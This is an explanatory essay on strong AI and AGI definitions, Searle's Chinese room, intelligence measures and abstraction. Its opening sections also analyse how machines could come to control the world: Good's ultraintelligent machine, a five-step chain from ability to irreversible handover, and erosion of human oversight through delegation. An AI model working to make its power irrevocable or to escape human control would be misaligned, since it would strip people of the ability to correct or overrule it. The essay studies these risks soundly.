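# Strong AI, abstraction and the idea of a world run by machines

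## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The name comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a plan for ten people to study the subject at Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956. The project was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The researchers wanted to find out how to make machines "use language, form abstractions and concepts", solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

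Communication and abstraction were therefore markers from the start, abilities that people take as a sign of how far machines have come towards human intelligence or past it. The proposal also linked the two. McCarthy and colleagues speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture, and that generalising means admitting a new word along with rules for how sentences containing it imply and are implied by others. If they were right, a machine that handled words properly would already be abstracting. They had less to say about abstraction itself. They thought a few types could be defined distinctly and several others less so, and that someone should try to classify them. Sixty-six years later, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) quoted the Dartmouth aims in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* and judged all of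 them still open. Her judgment predates ChatGPT and should now be read as a historical one.

The idea that thinking machines might come to rule also appeared early. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would be if machines came to think more intelligently than people do. He imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", in a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). The statistician Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would be the last invention people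 need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), had already discussed the politics. Good pictured machines making useful political and economic suggestions. If America and Russia each built one, the two would presumably confer, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which he called "a possible route to world government". He guessed the date would be 1978. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, so people would still have final control.

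### A chain of conditions

Good got from a clever machine to a governed world in about a page. The idea of a world that machines control needs at least five things to be true:

1. Machines have general ability: they can do the range of mental work that humans can do.
2. Their abstraction exceeds that of humans. Abstraction here means leaving out detail so that one idea covers many cases, and using that idea on new cases.
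3. They can carry plans through as well as think.
4. People and organisations hand them decisions.
5. People can no longer undo the handover in practice.

Evidence for one of these five conditions gives little support to the others, and each can hold while the next fails. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split the routes to an AI catastrophe into steps in much the same way, and say that every step needs its own empirical or theoretical argument.

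A machine might have general ability without superior abstraction. In 1962, Good allowed for something close to this, a ceiling on machine intelligence. Under that ceiling, machines would translate, write music and poetry, and transform research and trade, all at great speed, but most of their output would look uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought such a ceiling was unlikely, but the idea is coherent.

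It is also easy to imagine a machine that is better than humans at abstraction but cannot carry plans through. It might find a pattern no human had seen and still fail at a week of office work, where goals shift and many tasks depend on other people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued in November 2026 that a gap of this kind already exists. Naam compared well-known forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI, and found that the real research tasks AI can finish are much shorter than the forecasts imply and that the difference is growing. The comparison uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures.

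Machines may also carry out plans while people still make the decisions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its own work this way in September 2026. The magazine Fortune (2026) reported that several of its internal teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because AI now handled much of that work. The company said that people still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. OpenAI had good reason to reassure people when it gave this account, but the account does at least show that one condition can hold without the other.

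Finally, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating decisions does not by itself amount to disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to steer their economy, state or culture. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a shop that lets software set its prices can go back to setting them by hand, as long as somebody there still knows how.

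The later conditions do not strictly need the earlier ones, either. Banks let software score loan applications long before anyone had a machine with general ability, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that quite limited systems can be hard to control once they operate at sufficient scale or feed into consequential decisions. People who ask the popular question assume the chain, but there are other routes. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean the thesis that running the right program is enough to have a mind that understands. That thesis could be false and all five conditions could still come true, because none of them mentions a mind.

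### Doing the work, making the decisions, holding the power

Talk of machines "taking over" conflates three levels of machine involvement. At the lowest level, machines do the work. For example, a program drafts a letter, and a person reads, edits and signs it. At the middle level, machines make the decisions. A bank's fraud software blocks a card payment within a second without human approval, though the customer can call and have a clerk lift the block.

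At the highest grade, machines hold power that people cannot revoke. For example, the managers of a hospital that has let its scheduling staff go and thrown out the paper files may have every legal right to switch off the scheduling program. But the wards would stop working within a day, so the managers have to accept the program's schedules. One hospital could hire people again and recover in some months. The fear is that a whole society would be in the same position with nowhere outside to hire from.

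A system is machine-run if machines do the work and make the routine decisions, but people can still overrule them. It is machine-controlled if its course depends on machines' decisions and people can no longer overrule them without consequences they would find unacceptable.

People who work with AI every day distinguish between letting it do work and letting it make decisions. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 software developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their jobs, and sorted the answers onto a five-level scale. At the first level AI has no role, and at the second it only makes suggestions. At the third it produces the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. At the fourth it decides and acts while the developer keeps a veto, and at the fifth it acts with minimal human involvement. Most developers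 accepted AI producing work under their oversight. They were less willing to let it make decisions in tasks they identified with, and more willing in tasks that took a lot of effort. The finding about effort suggests that people give up decisions most readily where the work is hardest, which may also be where they are least able to check the result. The survey covers only one company, and it records what developers would accept, which may differ from what they do under deadline pressure.

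The point at which something machine-run becomes machine-controlled is harder to see, because no document records the change. Human approval does not settle the question. As *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, whether an action can be undone depends on the action and the cost of reversing it, whoever authorised it. Formal rights do not settle it either. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an old distinction in economics between formal authority, which exists on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A manager who picks from three options that a program has selected and described keeps formal authority but has lost some real authority. Habit reduces human control further. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" within which people accept decisions without further scrutiny,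 and warns that long chains of delegation between AI systems could weaken oversight in this way.

### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the current argument is about systems built on language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running again. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

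The weights begin as random numbers, and developers train them by running the program over an enormous collection of text. At each point the program computes probabilities for the next token, and a training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The procedure lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. This quantity is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes count heavily. Any grammar or facts about France that the weights come to hold are there because they helped to predict text, not because anyone wrote them in.

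A model at this stage does little more than continue text. Developers make it useful by training it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or an automatic checker score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out long working before it answers, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

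An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and seeing the results. Shivam's *AI in 2026* gives the example of booking a flight: a chatbot can explain how to do it, while an agent searches for flights, compares them, fills in the passenger's details and books once the passenger approves. Ordinary automation follows a plan that somebody fixed beforehand, whereas an agent, as The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* explains, draws up the plan and then carries it out.

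A model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, on 100 programming problems. Changes to the tools, context and feedback raised its score from 52.5% to 65.5%, with no change to its weights. A claim about what a model can do is therefore usually a claim about that model in a particular harness.

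Scores like these come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare systems, much like standardised exams. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so their scores no longer show which is better. Benaich reports that tests in mathematics, science and coding designed to last for years are now saturated within months. A high score can also overstate what a system can do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that by 2018 language models beat humans on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

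METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to get round saturation by measuring in human time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that relates this length to the agent's chance of success. The agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to 50%. Lee gives the horizons for software tasks: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the uncertainty range for the last figure was 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which was running out of tasks hard enough to measure it.

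### What AI can do in December 2026

The leading models now work as agents for hours at a stretch. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, by the programmer Willison (2026), finds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can build more or less any software that a person can clearly describe. Given five microphones in a room full of boxes, the model located the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. AI systems have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research tasks that agents finish on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. Results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs and in 25%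 at writing the code that serves finished models to users. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Secrecy makes measurement harder still for outsiders. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the testers extensive access and then redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative.

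## What "strong AI" means

The phrase "strong AI" has two meanings. Searle introduced it in 1980 for the thesis that the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. Other writers have since used it for a machine with general ability. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson used it this way in 2005, and that he thought such a system should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. This second idea is now usually called general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

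A mind and the ability to do human intellectual work could each exist without the other. A dog probably has a mind but cannot keep accounts, while a machine might keep accounts, write novels and run a laboratory without having a mind. Machines would not need minds to run the world, but Searle's argument still needs close examination because people often cite it as proof that there are limits to what machines can do.

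### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used as his example a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people infer that he didn't. Schank's program could answer such questions because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Its supporters said that the computer literally understood the story, and that the program explained how people understand stories. Searle called this position strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind.

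Searle then imagined doing the computer's job himself, locked in a room and knowing no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions. He uses a rulebook in English to choose which symbols to hand back, identifying them only by their shapes. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers look just like a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

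Searle later set the argument out in steps, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something, such as a hamburger.
3. Form by itself does not amount to meaning and does not suffice for it.
4. Therefore, running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

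The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and most of the dispute is about the claim that form does not suffice for meaning. The room is meant to support that claim because it has all of the form and apparently none of the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a shorter version. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false. One counterexample is enough because strong AI is a claim about every system that runs the program.

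### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

The most common reply, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scrap paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the steps in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still not know which symbol meant hamburger. He added that his stomach can also be described as processing information, so the systems reply would leave no good reason to deny that stomachs understand things.

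Critics think that memorising the rules changes nothing. Searle's head might then hold two minds, and the English-speaking one would know nothing of the other's thoughts. The philosopher David Cole, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagines someone passing in the question "How tall are you?" in Chinese. The answer will not give Searle's height or draw on his memories or opinions. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is not Searle, and his failure to understand it does not settle whether someone else does. Searle had argued in 1980 that such a "subsystem" would be nothing like a mind. In his view, the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part only knows which squiggle follows which. The two sides disagree about whether that is all the Chinese part knows.

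People who make the robot reply concede that a program shut in a room understands nothing. They argue that if the computer sat inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols would connect with the things they stand for, much as a child learns what a hamburger is by seeing and eating one. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he does not know this and is still only matching shapes. He also rightly pointed out that the reply gives up strong AI, because it adds a causal link with the world to the program. People who accept the reply think that some machines could understand, but not merely by running a program.

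Supporters of the brain-simulator reply imagine a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If she understands the story, they argue, it seems arbitrary to deny that the simulation does. Searle responded by imagining a man who follows a rulebook to open and close valves in a system of water pipes. Each connection stands for a synapse, and the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the physical powers of the brain that produce understanding. Cole countered by supposing that each neuron in his own brain were conscious and knew only its own small job. The neurons would find it absurd that together they understood English, but they would be wrong.

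The debate is unresolved. Searle's critics are right that the man's failure to understand does not entail that nothing in the room understands, and Cole's neuron example is a good reason to distrust intuitions about a large system seen from the inside. These objections weaken Searle's proof, but they do not establish that the room, or any computer, understands.

### Ability without understanding

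Even if Searle's argument is sound, it puts no limit on what machines can do. His example has to assume that the room's answers are as good as a native Chinese speaker's. If a Chinese speaker could tell the difference, that would show only that the rulebook was bad, and Searle would have proved nothing about good rulebooks.

The same goes for control. Suppose the slips of paper coming out of the room are orders to a stockbroker instead of answers about hamburgers. The broker buys and sells, prices move, and some companies lose their funding, just as they would if the writer of the slips understood finance. If the orders make money, people will have the same reasons to let the room handle more of the trading, and the same trouble taking the job back once nobody else knows how to do it.

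Searle's colleague Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that formal rules could not capture key features of human mental life. This suggests that machines built on such rules will fail at something, so their success can count against his claim. Searle's claim is different because he assumed that the machines would succeed, so their success cannot count against it. He accepted that machines can think. He wrote that brains are machines and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denied only that a program alone could be enough for thinking. This matters for other questions, such as whether it could be cruel to switch a machine off.

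### Five definitions of general AI

General ability concerns what a system can do or learn to do, and researchers have proposed very different ways to define it. The most abstract comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and settled on the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula:

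Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and μ (mu) is one of them. An environment might be a game of noughts and crosses, a maze or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale with a fixed maximum. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long, about one in a million. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula also works as a measure with a smaller set E.

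Nobody can calculate the full score for a real system, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K for all of them. The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that would need unlimited computing power. The formula is useful because it gives one possible meaning of "general" precisely, without referring to humans.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring skills. By his definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, a system is more intelligent if it is better at turning built-in knowledge and practice into skill at tasks that differ from what it has practised. If two programs play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, they would score the same on a test of playing strength. But by Chollet's definition the first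 is far more intelligent, provided that its makers did not build the skill in.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated depth from breadth. Depth is how well a system performs. Its levels are "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults), and "superhuman". Breadth is whether the system performs at that level on one kind of task or on a wide range. A chess program can be superhuman and narrow. Aguilera Briones (2026) reports in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that this scheme placed the leading language models at "emerging AGI". Most people had used AGI to mean the next level up, "competent AGI", which no public system had reached.

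In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of their thinking. This psychometric definition uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a century of statistical analysis of human test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 is AGI.

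GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 9 for general knowledge, but only 4 for vision and 3 for speed. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories. The tests for this are everyday requests, such as recalling a shopping list or the name of somebody the user met the day before.

Economic definitions are about work and leave out the mind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. The charter avoids this problem by referring to work rather than sales, but the work it covers changes over time. People with the job title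 "computer" were once paid to do arithmetic. When machines do a kind of work very cheaply, people stop paying each other much for it, and "most economically valuable work" comes to mean the work that is left.

### The dispute over averaging

The psychometric score is an average, and an average can be high even when a system fails completely at one ability. A system that scores 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 81. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

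Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean wrongly lets strengths make up for weaknesses. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a mind missing one ability cannot make full use of the rest. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. The result is the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1 and the geometric mean at *p* = 0, and it approaches the lowest single score as *p* falls further. His measure is the average of the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, on which GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24.

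Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system could score 90 overall and still be severely limited because it has no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The geometric mean also has faults. If the hypothetical system's lowest score rises from 0 to 1, its arithmetic mean rises only from 81 to 81.1, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to 57. It is hard to believe that one point of memory makes so much difference. Fourati avoids multiplying by zero by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. But that figure depends on the number he chose, and would be about 8 if the number were a thousand times smaller.

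Which average is better depends on what the system is for. If a firm can give the machine only the tasks it is good at and leave the rest to people, its strengths make up for its weaknesses. If the machine has to do the whole job alone, its worst ability may decide the outcome. A world run by machines is closer to the second case, so a machine's profile of weaknesses is more informative there than its total score.

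### Whether humans are general

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, objected to the idea of general AI, arguing that even human intelligence is not general. They argued that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people do not notice other tasks because they cannot do them. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever. He is excellent by human standards, but ordinary programs play far better, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess by any objective standard. They recommend replacing the goal of generality with systems that quickly learn to exceed humans at particular tasks that matter.

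LeCun had made this case before. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

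They are probably right about the word "general", but this barely affects the question of machine control. A machine that could do all the mental work humans do could take over that work, whether or not the word suits it. Their objection applies more strongly to Legg and Hutter, who do aim to cover all computable environments. The paper cites the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best on every problem. The theorem does not apply directly, because it treats all problems as equally likely, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight. The practical objection still holds, since no machine with finite resources could do well across such a large set of environments.

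### Four hard cases

Four cases show how far the definitions differ. One is a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a giant table. The table lists every conversation that could occur up to some length, and programmers have written a sensible reply to each in advance. The other cases are a program that proves theorems better than any mathematician but forgets everything after each proof, a five-year-old child, and a corporation with thousands of employees. The verdicts below are estimates, since nobody has run these tests.

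| Definition | Lookup table | Forgetful theorem prover | Five-year-old | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Very high | Low | Moderate | High |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | Zero | Low outside mathematics | High | Moderate |
| Levels (Morris) | Whatever its entries reach | Superhuman but narrow | "Emerging" at most | High and broad |
| Psychometric score (Hendrycks) | Up to 100 | Little more than 10 | Low, with good memory | Close to 100 |
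| Paid work (OpenAI) | Qualifies | Fails | Fails | Qualifies, but is not a machine |

Block's table does well by every definition that looks only at results. A large enough table could cover pictures and sounds as well as words, and it would never forget anything within a conversation, because each entry depends on everything that came before. Legg and Hutter cannot reject it for its size, because they consider resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition. Only Chollet's definition excludes it, because the table has all its abilities from the start and never learns. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin concludes that no definition based on behaviour alone can be right, because the only intelligence involved belongs to the people who wrote the table.

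The lookup-table example is a good objection to definitions of intelligence, but a weak one to the claim that a real machine is intelligent. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any machine that fits inside a building and can hold an open-ended conversation must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, and that language models only prove that an unintelligent system can be smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the example cannot show. How the table works hardly matters to the question of control, because a table that always gave the right order would be as powerful as a mind that did.

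The theorem prover is superhuman, but by most definitions it is nowhere near general. In the psychometric test, it would earn full marks for mathematics, a few points for deduction and almost nothing else. The memory test is worth only 10 of the 100 points, so the program's forgetfulness barely lowers its score. In practice, forgetfulness would be a much greater handicap, because the program could not build on its own theorems unless somebody wrote them down and fed them back in. The harness around a language model does this, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe such workarounds as "capability contortions" that can make a system look more general than it is.

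A five-year-old child shows nearly the reverse pattern. She cannot do algebra, reads little and earns nothing, so she fails by the standard of paid work and scores poorly against a well-educated adult. But she can retell yesterday's story, which GPT-5 could not, and she picks up a new game after a few rounds. If the definition is meant to capture what will matter later, the ability to learn may be a better guide than present skill. People expect the child, but not the theorem prover, to be able to do most jobs eventually.

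The corporation raises the question of what counts as one agent. It can write contracts, design engines and learn a new line of business, though slowly and at great expense. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require an agent to have one brain. Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard at an individual, not at the combined skills of all educated people, so a corporation would far exceed it. This matters because AI companies also combine many systems. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an unreleased model, according to the company, which then used the released GPT-6 Astra to formalise and check it. It would be wrong to credit Astra with both finding the solution and checking it. But a group of specialised systems working together could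 do a corporation's work even if none of them were general, and people worried about control should judge the group.

### Who says that general AI has arrived

The same evidence can support opposite verdicts on whether current systems are AGI, depending on the definition. Aguilera Briones took the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, and tested it against several kinds of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under psychometric or learning-based ones. Economic definitions couldn't settle it without data on whether AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, with evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more useful for comparing the definitions than for judging the newest models.

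The best-known argument that general AI is here appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, started from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they looked for ability across many subjects and depth in each. They sorted the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert work such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discoveries. They argued that language models had met the first two and that hardly any human meets the third.

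Chen and his co-authors argue largely from fairness: people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, so they should judge machines the same way. Searle answered this argument, which he called the "other minds" reply, in 1980. He said the issue was what people attribute to each other, not how they know it. His answer works if the question is about minds, but it has less force against Chen and his co-authors if "general intelligence" only means ability.

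A stronger objection, also in the comments on Daily Nous, is that they apply their definition unevenly. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it bias when critics say that humans can also move about and handle objects. They also hold that intelligence does not require autonomy, since an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent, whereas OpenAI's charter does require autonomy. A system could therefore be general by the *Nature* definition and still be unable to carry out a plan of its own, as it would have to in a world run by machines.

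Some people place the arrival of general AI even earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that predicting text well takes so much knowledge of the world that it opens up an unlimited range of other tasks. He treats generality and level of performance as separate, much as Morris and colleagues do. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first language models were general but not very good.

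Industry leaders have been less careful. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might later judge that AGI was created around then, perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, then said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both lead companies that gain from the belief that AGI has arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles that Astra did well on, said even a near-perfect score on them would not prove AGI.

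The main reply to the *Nature* article is *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They rely on Legg and Hutter and on Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, to argue that the term always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, not high scores on benchmarks. In their view language models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and break down when conditions change slightly. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence.

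This last argument is hard to reconcile with the definition they cite, because Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on how well an agent performs. Some of their evidence is also dated. They discounted AI's mathematical results at the time as quick recombination of known techniques on problems that were sometimes merely obscure. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Their point about reliability under changed conditions does not depend on those examples.

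Musk responded to the Riemann proof two days later by declaring that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), LeCun answered that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He also said that robots could not match an untrained eight-year-old. Musk and LeCun can both be right about the facts, because Musk was reacting to one impressive achievement while LeCun was considering breadth and speed of learning.

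Other researchers think general AI is close but not here yet. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, which is close to Chollet's definition. Chen and his co-authors reject that standard because, they argue, a chess master who needed ten years of training plays as well as one who needed only one. Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. In April he had named continual learning, memory and consistency among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

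In November 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work they can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people. When he asked for original research, the model chose a question about company registration fees, found the data and wrote a paper that he thought was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis after every criticism and never cut anything. It also built him an accurate but joyless website about a poetry course, and identified the problem only after he complained.

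## What abstraction is

Abstraction here means leaving out detail so that one idea covers many cases. It takes at least four forms: compression, grouping situations, drawing analogies and forming new concepts. A system can be good at one and bad at another, so anyone who claims that machines abstract better than people needs to specify which ability they mean.

### Compression

A compressed description consists of a rule, plus whatever someone who knows the rule still needs in order to rebuild the data. This is called a two-part code, and its total length is

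L(H) + L(D | H)

where H is the rule, D is the data, L(H) is the length of the rule in bits and L(D | H) is the length of the data given the rule. The best rule is the one that makes the total smallest.

Suppose a string of 1,000 binary digits consists of 01 repeated 500 times, and naming a type of rule takes 20 bits. The rule "repeat 01 500 times" then needs another 2 bits for the pattern and 9 for the number of repetitions, since nine bits can express any number up to 511.

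| Rule | Rule (bits) | Data given the rule (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digits have no pattern | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Half the digits are 1s | 20 | 995 | 1,015 |
| Repeat 01 500 times | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| A full copy of the string | 1,020 | 0 | 1,020 |

Saying that half the digits are 1s is accurate but saves only 5 bits, because about 10^299 strings fit that description. A full copy fits perfectly and saves nothing. If three digits are flipped, the repeating rule is still the shortest description, because each exception takes only about 10 bits to locate and the total rises to about 61. The repeating rule also predicts that the next digit will be 0, which the copy cannot do. The 20-bit figure depends on the language used to write the rules, but that matters less as the data get longer.

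Some researchers think that understanding is largely compression. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program built to solve the ARC-AGI puzzles without a neural network. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some hidden change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The program searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13% of the public puzzles in the second version of the set, at a cost of $0.000035 each. But the search also relies on built-in ideas that nearly all people share, such as counting and movement, so compression alone does not explain the result.

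Compression can also be shallow. A zip program shrinks a novel by finding repeated strings of letters, which don't help anyone follow the plot.

### Grouping situations

To act, an agent needs to know which differences it can ignore. A state abstraction is a function φ (phi) that maps each detailed state *s* of the world to a coarser one, φ(*s*). Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that people do well at complex tasks partly because they drop irrelevant information and plan with a much smaller model, without losing much performance.

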